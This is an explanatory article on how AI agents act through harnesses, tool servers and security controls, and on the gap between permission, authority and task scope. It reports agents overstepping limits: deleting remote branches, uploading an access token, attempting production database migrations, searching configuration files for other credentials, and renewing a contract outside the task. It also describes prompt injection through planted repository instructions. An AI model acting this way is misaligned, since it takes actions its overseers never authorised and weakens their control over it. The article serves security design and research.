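# What AI agents are permitted to do and what they do inside organisations' security systems

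## How an agent's action travels from the model to the infrastructure

An AI agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop, letting the model choose and call tools to carry out a task. On its own the model only produces text, but through tools it can read a file, run a program, query a database or send a message. Companies use agents to write software, run servers and handle office work such as invoices, and give them credentials (passwords, keys, access tokens) for internal systems. Their security teams then have to decide what an agent may do and find out afterwards what it did, mostly with equipment designed for ordinary programs.

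How well that equipment works depends a good deal on where it sits. After the model chooses an action, the action passes through several layers of software before it changes a file or uploads a document. Different teams, and sometimes different companies, run these layers.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a programmer's own computer. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the working directory and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request, the harness carries it out, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model replies with a message for the user instead. A turn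 may contain hundreds of tool calls.

In Bolin's example, the tool call contains the name of a tool (`shell`), a command that prints a file, and the directory to run it in. The harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the prompt under a matching identifier. The model never accesses the disk itself, but the contents arrive as text in the same prompt as the instructions, so a sentence in a file can affect the next tool call. For that reason, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to assume that an agent's context is untrusted.

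According to *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the harness maintains the loop and the session state, routes tool calls, mediates access to the shell, files and network, and returns results to the model. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents a harness built around the difference between actions the model proposes and actions the host application authorises. A rule that refuses an action before it starts fits naturally between the proposal and the authorisation.

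Such a rule can take two forms, and Codex uses both. One is a message in the prompt that specifies which folders the model may write to, what network access it has and when it should ask the user for permission. The other is a sandbox, an environment that limits what a running program can reach. The message only guides the model, but the sandbox's limits apply regardless of what the model writes. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, and that tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

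Many of those outside tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol for communication between a harness and tool servers. A tool server is a program that offers some capability, such as searching a company's support tickets, and may run on the same machine or across the internet. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the application that contains the model the host. The host opens a separate client for each server. It keeps the full conversation, handles the user's authorisation decisions and enforces security policy, while each server receives only the context it needs.

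Model Context Protocol (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them without a person choosing each one. It also states that a human should always be able to deny a call. In technical standards "should" marks a recommendation, so an implementation can leave the human out.

A company can also place a gateway between the harness and the tool servers to accept or refuse requests. A new version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) made this easier in July by requiring the tool's name in the header of each web request, so that a gateway can authorise a call without parsing the body. The arguments remain in the body. In the project's own example, the header contains `search` and the body contains the query, so a gateway that reads only headers can identify the tool but cannot distinguish a harmless query from a sensitive one.

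### The security tools already in place

Most large companies had six kinds of control before they had agents.

In code review, a second programmer reads a change before it enters the main version of a program, looking for mistakes, security holes and changes that nobody asked for. GitHub, the code-hosting company, maintains this practice for its hosted agent, Copilot cloud agent, by preventing the person who asked the agent for a change from approving it.

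Static analysis examines code without running it. It follows the possible paths through a program and flags patterns that tend to cause trouble, such as a password in the source code or a database query that includes unchecked user input.

Identity and access management gives each person and program an account, verifies who is using it, and controls which systems the account can use and what it can do there. Administrators try to grant each account only the access its work requires.

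Endpoint detection is software on laptops and servers that records which programs start, which files they change and which connections they open. It raises an alarm or stops a program when the activity resembles an attack or departs from the usual pattern.

Data-loss prevention software searches outgoing email, uploads and file copies for material that should stay inside the company, such as customer records or source code. It identifies this material by patterns, labels or fingerprints of known documents, and it can block the transfer or alert someone.

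Central log analysis collects records from all these systems in one store, where analysts search them and automatic rules check for suspicious combinations, such as a login from a new country followed by a large download.

These controls depend on the assumption that code someone can inspect determines what a program will do. OpenAI writes that conventional software typically follows a path its developers defined in advance. Code review and static analysis depend directly on this. Access management depends on it when an administrator reads what access a payroll program needs and grants exactly that. Endpoint detection and log analysis depend on it less visibly, because comparing a program's activity with its "usual pattern" is useful only if the same code keeps producing the same behaviour. Data-loss prevention depends on it least, because it examines the data regardless of which program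 sends it.

A harness is ordinary code that an engineer can review. The code lists the tools and carries out the calls that the model returns, but it does not specify which calls the model will make.

### One test run, layer by layer

OpenAI gives the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository's parser, the part of a program that reads structured input. The agent is allowed to inspect the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, which is a proposed change that awaits review. It is not allowed to bypass security controls or put code into production. Suppose also that the agent runs the tests through a shell script already in the repository, and that the script writes a results file and opens a network connection to upload it to a cloud storage service.

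The request to run the tests and its consequences touch up to seven layers. Companies divide the ownership differently, but a common arrangement is this:

| Layer | Team that usually owns it | Control that usually sits there |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | Model provider, with the team that built the agent | Instructions to the model; classifiers that screen its input and output |
| Harness dispatch | Developer-tools or engineering team | Permission rules; requests for a person's approval |
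| Tool server or gateway | Platform or integration team | Gateway policy on tools and arguments |
| Operating system | IT or endpoint security team | Sandbox; endpoint detection; kernel-level monitoring |
| Network | Network security team | Firewall or outgoing proxy; data-loss prevention |
| Cloud or business application | Cloud team or the application's owner | Identity and access management; the application's own rules |
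| Log store | Security operations team | Central log analysis |

At the first layer, the action is a few words of text. After editing the parser, the model returns a tool call with the tool's name, `shell`, and a command that runs the script. A classifier that screens this output receives the script's name but not its contents, unless an earlier step printed them into the prompt.

The harness then parses the call, finds the matching tool and applies its permission rules. A typical rule lets the agent run tests without asking and requires the developer's approval for anything else. If the rule allows the command, the harness starts a shell, and from then on a conventional program is running.

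The shell tool belongs to the harness, so no tool server is involved. If the agent had looked up the bug report in the company's ticketing system over MCP, that request would have gone through the gateway. The test run would also go through it if the company offered its test runner as an MCP tool. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) counts 15 paths by which a harness's actions can take effect. The test script uses at least two of them: subprocess execution (a program the harness starts) and direct network egress (an outgoing connection that is not a call to a tool server). Neither path has to go through a gateway.

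In the operating system, one tool call produces many events. The shell reads the script, the script starts the test programs, and one of them creates the results file. Zheng and colleagues point out that a single tool call can run arbitrary scripts and touch many files, while a check on tool calls covers only the initial request. The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every file operation and every new process, so kernel-level monitoring can record the write to the results file. But according to Toyoda and colleagues, kernel-level records lack the content a program sent and mix the agent's events with those of unrelated processes.

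The upload then leaves the machine. A firewall compares the destination with a list of allowed addresses, and data-loss prevention may examine the file if it can read the traffic. Copilot cloud agent has such a firewall. When it blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it. According to GitHub's *Customize the firewall*, the firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its own command-line tool. These would include the test script, but MCP servers are not covered.

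The storage service receives the upload as a request with a credential attached. It checks whether that credential may write to that location, then accepts or refuses the request. An ordinary upload doesn't include the information that a test script sent the file, that an agent started the script, or that the developer had asked only for a bug fix.

Each layer also writes its own record, and the company copies some or all of these records into the log store. The prompt is a poor archive because Codex, Bolin explains, replaces a conversation that grows too long with a shorter list of items representing what has happened so far. A team that wants the original tool calls has to keep them somewhere else.

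### Local, hosted and split harnesses

Who can install a control or read its records depends on where the harness runs. When Codex CLI runs locally on a company laptop, the company controls the machine, the network and the accounts. The model provider operates only the model, although it receives the prompts and tool results that the harness sends. The test script runs on the laptop, where the company's endpoint detection is already installed, so the company's own records can include both the file write and the upload.

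In a hosted deployment, the provider runs the harness as well, and usually the machine that executes the tools. GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* describes a temporary environment on GitHub's automation service where the agent explores code and runs tests. The results file from the parser task would then appear on a machine that the customer's IT team never set up, and the customer would see only what the provider chose to expose about it. For these deployments, OpenAI makes the provider responsible for securing the service and isolating customers from one another, while the customer still decides who may invoke the agent, which data it may reach and when someone must approve an action.

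The provider's internal design matters to the customer because it can determine whether generated code has access to credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company first ran the harness, the session log and the code that its Claude models generated in a single container, an isolated environment on a server. The container also held credentials, which the generated code could reach. Anthropic then separated the parts. The harness now calls the sandbox where the generated code runs as it would any other tool, and the log is an append-only record outside both. MCP calls go through a proxy that fetches the credentials from a vault, so neither the harness nor the generated code holds them.

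In a split deployment, the provider runs the agent loop and the customer runs the tools. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a sandbox on infrastructure the customer controls and a small customer-run gateway that connects the hosted agent to MCP servers inside the private network. GitHub also lets customers run its agent's environment on their own machines. OpenAI says customers remain responsible for a gateway they manage, even when a remote agent initiates the request.

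In the parser bug case, a split means that the provider has the records of the model's output and the harness's decision to run the script, while the customer's systems have the records of the file write, the connection and the upload. To connect the upload to the developer's request, an investigator needs records from both companies and an identifier that appears in both sets.

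## Permission, authority and task scope: three meanings of "allowed"

Whether the agent in the parser example overstepped depends on what we mean by "allowed". The storage service accepted the credential, so its access rules allowed the upload. The harness had a rule about running tests but none about what a test script may send. The developer had asked for a bug fix and may not have known that the script uploads anything.

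### Four sets

For one agent and one task, it helps to keep four sets apart.

| Set | What belongs to it | In the parser task | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Every action that an access rule or credential explicitly lets the agent do | Edit the repository, run tests, push or delete branches | Read the access rules |
| Authority | Every effect the agent can bring about, directly or through other programs | All of the above, plus whatever the test script does | Trace how every program within the agent's reach will respond |
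| Task scope | The actions that the developer and the company meant to authorise | Inspect the code, run approved tests, open a draft pull request | Ask them, or infer it from the request |
| Actions taken | What the agent does in this run | Edit the parser, run the script | Read the records |

An action here includes its target and arguments, so deleting the agent's own branch and deleting a colleague's branch are different actions, even if the commands look almost the same. Authority consists of the effects an agent can cause, some of which depend on programs that whoever wrote the access rule never considered.

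If the agent's task is to fix a parser but its repository token can also delete branches, the right to delete is excess permission from the moment someone issues the token, even if the agent never uses it. If the agent does delete a branch, an access check will pass the action because it is permitted, even though it is outside the task. The upload may belong to a different gap, between authority and permission. Suppose that nobody gave the agent a right to send files out, but the script carries its own credential. The agent could then cause the upload even though no rule permitted it to.

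An effect may be wanted even if no permission covers it. If the team relies on the uploaded results, for example, the upload is within the task scope and only the rules are incomplete. A task can also require something that no permission covers. The agent then has to stop, ask, or look for another way, and some of the cases below start at that point.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out the principle of least privilege, the principle that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Its main purpose was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. The paper's glossary defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading as opposed to writing. Under that definition, an administrator applies the principle by removing permissions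 the job does not require.

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) found it unclear whether the principle of least privilege means least permission or least authority, and considered the difference enormous. It defines permissions as what a program may do to objects it can access directly. Authority also includes the effects a program can cause through permitted interactions with other programs. In the paper's example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Alice may talk to Bob. If she sends him copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file even though he lacks permission, and neither has broken a rule. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), by Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, proposed formal versions of these definitions for a small programming language.

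Permission also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, while authority doesn't. The script's credential is a permission to upload under the storage service's rules, but the harness rules grant no such permission. Authority is the same in both cases because the file leaves the laptop either way.

An administrator can read permissions off a list but has to work out authority. Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to bound it. An analyst can use only the arrangement of permissions and assume that every program might do anything it has permission to do, or can get a tighter bound by also considering how some of the programs behave. For a system that includes an agent, this suggests assuming that the agent might do anything it has permission to do, while relying on the behaviour of the ordinary programs around it, such as a mail server that refuses outside addresses.

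Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true story" about a program that used its permissions for the wrong person. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had given its compiler a licence to write files in the compiler's home directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and let it write to the file, and the billing information was lost.

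The compiler had permission to write there, but the user did not. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler drawing authority from both its own licence and the user who ran it, with no way to keep the two apart. Checking file names wouldn't have solved this, since the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have good reason to write there. The engineers added a way to switch between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and receive one from the user for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not direct output to it.

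This remedy works because the compiler writes statistics at one point in its code and debugging output at another, so a programmer can attach the right capability to each. An agent has no such fixed points, because the model picks each tool and target based on a prompt that mixes instructions with retrieved text.

### The invoice agent

In an example from OpenAI's guide to agent security, an agent that processes invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. Even if the payment rules permit both the vendor and the amount, OpenAI places the renewal outside the agent's task because signing a contract has legal consequences.

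This action is therefore permitted but outside the task. The job arguably requires it, since invoice processing may stop when the subscription lapses. Saltzer and Schroeder's test is what the job needs, but the test here is what the organisation meant to authorise, so an agent that reasons only from what it needs will get this case wrong.

OpenAI compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent would do the same work. An employee who comes across the renewal recognises a new commitment and escalates it. A conventional program stops because the renewal falls outside its rules. An agent may infer that the renewal supports its task and attempt the payment. All three could hold the same payment permission, which is broader than the task requires. The conventional program normally doesn't use the extra permission, because its developers wrote something close to the task scope into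 its code. Training and the prospect of having to explain the purchase hold the employee back, but neither dependably limits an agent.

The comparison makes employees and conventional programs look better than they are. People do sign contracts they shouldn't, and Hardy's compiler was a conventional program. The example is also constructed, so it shows that the gap can exist but not how often it arises with agents.

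OpenAI recommends "task-scoped authority" and an approval that does not depend on the agent. It uses "authority" to mean what the task authorises, which is closer to task scope than to authority in Miller and Shapiro's sense. Two of its other terms are closer to their sense. "Reachable surface" is the data, systems, actions and destinations within an agent's reach, and "maximum completed effect" is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision. If the invoice agent needs separate approval for new commitments, its maximum completed effect falls from a signed contract to a routine payment, while its payment permission stays the same.

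### Cases that test the definitions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives three examples from an internal log of misbehaviour by its coding agent. The agent deleted remote branches of a repository after misinterpreting an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal compute cluster, and attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) against a production database. Anthropic published one line on each and didn't include the access rules that applied, so classifying them involves some guessing.

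The deletion succeeded, which suggests that the agent had permission for it, even though it was outside the task. The same is probably true of the token upload, but that also affects authority, because any person or program on the cluster that can read the token may be able to act on GitHub in the engineer's name. Anthropic writes only that the agent attempted the migrations. If the database refused them, the agent had no permission and changed nothing, but the attempt was still outside the task. Task scope therefore applies to attempts as well as completed actions, and a team that counts only completed damage would miss a refused migration.

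Another example that Anthropic adapted from the log is harder to classify. An agent hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. It had permission to read the files, and if it had found a token and used it, the service behind the token would have accepted the request as permitted. But nobody had granted the agent access to that service. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, there is a permission in the service's frame but not in the administrator's, and the agent's authority includes whatever the token gives access to.

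A shared agent can create the same gap for its users. An article in The Hacker News describes a marketing team's agent that has broad access to customer data because it serves people in many roles. John, a new employee with deliberately limited access, asks it to analyse why customers leave, and it returns sensitive details about specific customers that he could not have opened himself. The article states that "no policy was violated". John is in the same position as Bob, and the agent is in Alice's. The agent was permitted to run the query, but whether the query was in scope depends on whether John's intention or the company's counts. John got the analysis he asked for, but the company had meant to keep those details from him. Wing Security, which sells a product for this problem, contributed the article and does not identify the company, so the case illustrates the problem but is not evidence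 of an incident.

Text in a document can also steer an agent. OpenAI extends its parser example by adding instructions in the repository to install an unapproved dependency and disable a security test. The agent can edit the repository, so it may well have permission to change the test file, but this action is also outside the developer's task, which excludes bypassing security controls. Whoever planted the instructions acts through the agent's permissions, as the Tymshare user acted through the compiler's.

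Anthropic distinguishes four causes of dangerous actions: overeagerness, an honest mistake about what an action will affect, prompt injection (instructions planted in material the agent reads), and a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic said it did not see the last of these in practice at the time. Its defence is to block the action in all four cases. That fits the definitions, because task scope depends on what the person authorised, not on why the agent exceeded it. The causes are also hard to tell apart. Anthropic attributes all three log entries to overeagerness, but a misinterpreted instruction sounds more like an honest mistake.

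The source of an instruction can matter. If a developer tells an agent to follow the setup steps in a particular file, installing the packages listed there is part of the task, but finding the same steps in a file the developer never mentioned gives the agent no authority to follow them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping separate records of who passed authority to whom and where each piece of content came from. A check on a tool call would then use both records to determine whether the delegation covers the action and whether the content that prompted it had the authority to do so. The paper treats prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy problem, in which an agent uses the user's authority to carry out instructions from untrusted content.

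### A ratio of trust to risk

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, offer a more general diagnosis, which they call a trust-authorization mismatch. An organisation grants permissions once, while the agent's trustworthiness changes with everything it reads. An agent that has just taken in a hostile web page keeps the same access as before. (The paper also argues that no procedure can decide in advance whether an arbitrary agent will stay within its permissions.)

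Their Belief-Intention-Permission framework divides an agent's work into three stages. The agent forms a picture of the situation from its context (belief), makes a plan (intention), and asks the system to carry it out (permission). The framework then turns the permission decision into a ratio:

safety margin = (belief trust × intention trust) ÷ risk

Belief trust is the product of three scores, for the source of the data, the model's confidence and the consistency of its reasoning. Intention trust is the product of two, for the tool's origin and the safety of what the tool returns. Risk is the highest of three scores: how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to reverse, and how far its effects could spread. The action goes ahead if the ratio of trust to risk reaches an upper threshold. The system asks a person if the ratio is between the upper threshold and a lower one, and refuses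 the action if the ratio is below the lower one.

Someone has to supply the scores used in the ratio, and Shi and colleagues assign them by hand in two worked cases. In one, an assistant on a phone tries to buy tickets for its user by tapping the screen far faster than a person could, and payment and messaging services freeze the account. Belief trust is 1.0, tool trust 0.9 and risk 0.9. A score of 0.2 for the machine-like tapping brings the ratio down to 0.2, against a threshold of 1.2. Shi and colleagues first describe this score as the safety of the tool's return value, then enter it in the formula as "scheme trust", a term absent from the model's definition. Anyone who scored the tapping at 0.9 would get a very different ratio, and the paper gives no procedure for choosing between the two scores.

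The paper lists benchmarks for five of the eight scores. A benchmark mostly measures how a model or tool performs across many test cases, not how far to trust one action now. Taking the highest of the three kinds of risk requires a common scale, but the paper measures confidentiality in bits of leaked information and irreversibility by the cost of restoring the system, and gives no way to convert between them.

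The arithmetic also causes problems. Trust cannot exceed 1, so at the ticket case's risk of 0.9, even a perfectly trusted agent has a ratio of only 1.11, below the threshold of 1.2. For any action that risky, no trust scores can lead to approval, and the ratio works only as a limit on risk. Because the trust scores are multiplied together, each additional score below 1 also lowers the result, so five good scores of 0.9 give a trust of 0.59.

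For the invoice agent, the more serious problem is that the ratio has no term for task scope. The agent has a legitimate user, accurate data and a trusted payment tool. If someone rates the risk of a small payment at 0.5, the ratio could be as high as 2, and the renewal would go through. In the paper's second case, an advertisement contains hidden instructions for an agent to transfer money. Here Shi and colleagues do score whether the transfer fits what the user was doing, but the model's definition of intention trust does not include this judgement about task scope.

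Shi and colleagues say they intend the framework as a way to sort existing work, not as a rigid guide. It is reasonable for that purpose because it identifies something that a fixed access list leaves out. Someone must still determine the task scope before the framework can be used as a decision rule.

### What narrower grants can fix

A security engineer might reply that this is ordinary over-provisioning. Miller and Shapiro complained in 2003 that a game of Solitaire ran with all of its user's authority and could search the user's email. Surapani and colleagues say that none of the individual principles they apply to agents is new. Narrower grants would deal with several of the cases above. A token without the right to delete remote branches would have prevented the deletion. An agent without a production credential can't migrate the production database. If the marketing agent ran each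 query with the requester's own access, John would get only what he could already open. These limits work whatever the cause of the agent's behaviour, and they don't depend on knowing what the agent intended.

Experiments partly support this view. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 720 requests in areas such as banking and healthcare, with six tools available for each request. It defined the authorised scope as the smallest set of tools sufficient for the literal request, and counted any other tool called as excess. For example, a customer's request for a checking balance needs one lookup, but an agent might also fetch card details and past transactions. On average, the models called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as necessary. Of five changes to the prompt, only an exact list of permitted tools cut the excess substantially without making the agents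 miss more of the necessary tools.

That list came from the benchmark's answer key, though, and a company seldom knows which tools a request needs before the work starts. Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that needs no answer key, in which the agent justifies each planned call from the request and a filter removes calls without a justification. This reduced the excess by 43% when weighted by the kinds of personal data involved. They distinguish their literal standard from what a user would want and from what a company's policy permits, so an "excess" call isn't always unwelcome or harmful.

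Agents also choose badly among permitted tools. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 scenarios, each with three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, any of which could complete the task. They included no attacker, but made calls to the lower-privilege tools fail with temporary faults such as connection errors. Six of the eleven models used a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios while an untried lower-privilege one remained. GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than 10%, but more often as failures accumulated. It used a higher-privilege tool in 5 cases before trying any lower-privilege tool, in 13 after trying one, and in 35 after trying two. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark, also reports that agents across model families use more privilege than they need under ordinary conditions.

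Removing the higher-privilege tools would solve the problem in these scenarios, since Yang and colleagues made sure that the other tools were sufficient. Outside a benchmark, a narrow tool may really be broken, and the agent may then legitimately need more access. OpenAI advises pausing at that point to request a decision instead of quietly widening access. A milder measure is to label each tool with its privilege level. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reran the 544 scenarios on eight models and found that labels lowered over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. It recommends labels to complement enforcement, not replace it.

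Narrow permissions are hardest to write when the agent has to find out what the task involves. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. `cp` receives two file names and opens the files itself, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. `cat`, used with redirection, receives two files that the user's shell has already opened, and needs no other access. A developer who asks for a bug fix can't hand over the right files, because finding them is part of the job. The agent needs access to all the places where the fault might be, and some of that access will prove unnecessary.

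Permissions can also be risky in combination even when each is harmless alone. An agent that summarises customer cases and sends replies needs permission both to read the cases and to send messages, but together these permissions let it send a customer's data to a stranger. Controls therefore have to check what each message contains and where it is going.

The renewal in OpenAI's example may also be hard to distinguish from a routine invoice, because it may use the same payment tool, vendor and limit. A company could probably catch it by requiring every payment to match a purchase order. But the agent would then behave more like the conventional program, stopping at whatever the rule's author did not foresee, and the company presumably chose an agent to avoid some of those stops.

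Vague requests leave the scope open. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, precise requests produced almost no excess, while vague versions of the same requests produced a 2.7-fold excess. They suggest an explanation but do not claim to have proven it. If omitting a necessary tool causes a loss of *m* and an unnecessary call causes a loss of *u*, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to call every tool whose chance of being necessary exceeds *u* / (*m* + *u*). When the loss from an omission is four times the loss from an unnecessary call, that threshold is 20%, and a vague request raises many tools' chances above it.

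Anthropic checks agents' actions with a classifier that treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. When a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", it may be unclear whether this includes remote branches. An administrator can remove permission to delete remote branches, but that restriction applies to every user, including those who want them deleted.

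## Why review before deployment does not settle what an agent will do

Companies check how ordinary software will behave before release by reading the code, running static analysis and testing it. These methods are also useful for agents, but they cannot settle how an agent will use the permissions it still has after an administrator has narrowed them as far as possible. The model picks the tool and the target at run time, often based on text that did not exist during the review.

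### Following data through ordinary code

Taint analysis is a form of static analysis that tracks where sensitive or untrusted data can end up. An analyst lists the sources, where such data enters the program, and the sinks, where it could do harm. The analyser then marks every value that comes from a source as tainted and follows it through the code. This function emails the start of a support ticket to an archive:

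```python
def archive(ticket_id):
    text = tickets.read(ticket_id)              # source
    summary = text[:200]
    mail.send("archive@example.com", summary)   # sink
```

The analyser marks `text` as tainted because ticket contents are a source. The next line computes `summary` from `text`, so the taint spreads to `summary`. The last line passes `summary` to `mail.send`, and the analyser reports a flow from source to sink. If the programmer changed the second line to `summary = redact(text)` and the analyst had listed `redact` as a function that makes data safe, the taint would stop there.

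The result holds for every ticket, including future ones, because the same three lines handle them all. When the program calls a function whose code the analyser cannot read, the analyser uses a data-flow summary, a short statement of which inputs reach the output. Engineers have written these summaries for web requests, phone operating systems and many common libraries.

### When the model picks the call

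A harness that gives an agent the same abilities might contain this loop:

```python
tools = {"read_ticket": tickets.read,
         "save_note": notes.save,
         "send_mail": mail.send}

while True:
    reply = model(messages)
    if reply.tool is None:
        break
    result = tools[reply.tool](**reply.args)
    messages.append(result)
```

The line that begins with `result` carries out every action the agent takes. `reply.tool` determines which function that line calls, and `reply.args` supplies the arguments. Both come from `model(messages)`. No line in the code connects a ticket to an email. They become connected only during a run, when the model reads a ticket, the harness adds the text to `messages`, and the next reply names `send_mail` with some of that text in its arguments.

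To follow the data, the analyser needs a summary of `model`, but there is no code to derive one from. If it assumes that everything in the prompt reaches the output, any tool's result may flow into any tool's arguments. That gives 9 possible flows for three tools and 400 for twenty, most of which may never occur. If it assumes that nothing in the prompt reaches the output, it misses the leaked ticket. The widely used analysers CodeQL and Semgrep make the second assumption, according to *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They treat a model's reply as opaque and never mark it as a source.

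Xu and colleagues tested how much a better summary would help. They collected 8,119 examples from real Python programs, each pairing a value inserted into a prompt with the model's output. Language models sorted the pairs into 25 categories, from word-for-word copying to no visible trace of the input, and the taint stopped at pairs with no trace. The method scored 81.7% on F1, which combines the share of reported flows that are real with the share of real flows that are reported. Assuming that every input affects the output scored 47.5%. If that assumption missed no real flows, only about three in ten of the flows it reported were real.

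The loss at a single call can be much smaller. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 12–14% of the inserted values never reached the output, because the model ignored them, lacked the context to use them or refused the request. But an agent adds each tainted output to the prompt for its next call, so unnecessary taint builds up over a run.

*Sightline* tries to remove this excess by examining attention, the part of a language model that moves information from one position in the text to another. The paper proves that a small change to an input can affect the output only through attention to that input. The proof doesn't give a safe cut-off, because a model can attend heavily to an input without using it, and an input it barely attends to can still decide the output. Xu and colleagues therefore calibrated their tool on labelled examples so that it would miss about 1% of real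 flows. At that setting it removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of the false ones, depending on the model. The 1% is an average over the places in the code where a program calls a model. It holds only if new calls resemble the ones used for calibration, and an attacker who writes the input has no reason to keep them similar.

Both methods also work only after the model has produced output. *Sightline* summarises recorded calls. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* used a program to guess plausible values for each prompt and run the prompt with them. A company can use such summaries to monitor an agent or investigate an incident, but a summary of one call doesn't cover the next, whereas the analysis of `archive` covers every ticket.

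Analysers built for agents mostly include paths that an agent may never take. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) draws a graph of an agent program's prompts, tools, memory and approval rules, connecting everything that the program's structure allows. In the paper's example, a research agent can search the web or hand over to a second agent, which can send email. The analysis cannot determine whether the first agent will search or hand over, or whether the second will send anything. It can establish that the email tool always requires approval, because a programmer wrote that into the configuration. The method found 238 risky paths from a prompt to a powerful tool across 5,399 agent programs. *AgentRaft* (2026) starts from tools whose inputs and outputs are compatible, such as reading an email and sending one, then uses a language model to discard the links that make no sense. This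 shortens the list but relies on one model's judgement about what another might do.

### Randomness and unseen inputs

People often say that review before deployment cannot settle what an agent will do because language models are random. A model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software around it draws one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an article from the software security firm Trail of Bits, points out that a request to add error handling might produce exception handling in one run and input checks or logging in another.

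Even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most likely token, the same prompt may produce different outputs. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server that processes many requests together may add numbers in a different order when the size of the group changes. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the software takes, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token. A provider can also replace the model, and Trail of Bits notes that this changes behaviour even at temperature zero.

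If an engineer removed all of this variation, an investigator could replay a recorded prompt and get the same action, which would help a great deal after an incident. But reviewers would still not know what the agent would do with a prompt they had never seen. If the agent obeyed instructions planted in a file in the parser repository, it would obey them every time.

Models already behave almost deterministically in many cases. Xu and colleagues found that for one in five outputs of Qwen3-8B, an open model, less than 1% of the probability went to tokens other than those in the output. One of their examples is a short decision that the model makes with near certainty but that depends entirely on the user's query, so someone who has the code but not the query cannot predict it.

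Agreement between models doesn't guarantee that they are right. Trail of Bits asked three leading models to translate a C function that adds one to an integer, and all three returned the same Python function, which changed the meaning. If the sum is too large for the integer's type, the result is undefined in C, whereas Python produces the larger number. By contrast, a program that picks one of three backup servers at random is easy to review, because the code lists all three.

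Several things can change an agent's behaviour without changing a line of its code:

| What changes | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider puts a newer model behind the same name | Model provider |
| Prompt | Someone adds "finish without asking" to the standing instructions | The team running the agent, or a user |
| Tool description | A new description makes a tool sound suitable for more tasks | Whoever runs the tool server |
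| Retrieved text | A customer writes a new support ticket | Anyone who can write where the agent reads |
| Memory | The agent saves a note that it will read next week | The agent, and anyone whose text influenced the note |

A company can pin the model version if the provider allows it, and can keep prompts and tool descriptions in the repository so that changes to them go through code review. Reviewers can then see changes to the wording, but it is harder for them to predict how those changes will affect the agent's behaviour. They also cannot review text that doesn't exist until after deployment, such as a new customer ticket.

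### The undecidability argument

In the survey that proposed the ratio of trust to risk, Shi and colleagues also try to prove their claim that no procedure can decide in advance whether an arbitrary agent will stay within its permissions. Their first proof goes like this:

1. An agent with external memory and repeated tool use is Turing complete, which means that it can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough time and memory.
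2. An agent is safe if it never produces a sequence of actions that violates a given set of permissions, whatever input it receives.
3. Suppose that a perfect verifier exists. It takes any agent and always answers correctly whether the agent is safe.
4. Take any program and any input to it. Build an agent with instructions to ignore everything from outside, simulate the program on that input, and carry out a forbidden deletion if and only if the program stops.
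5. If the verifier calls this agent unsafe, the program stops at some point. If it calls the agent safe, the program runs forever.
6. The verifier would therefore solve the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this, so the perfect verifier cannot exist.

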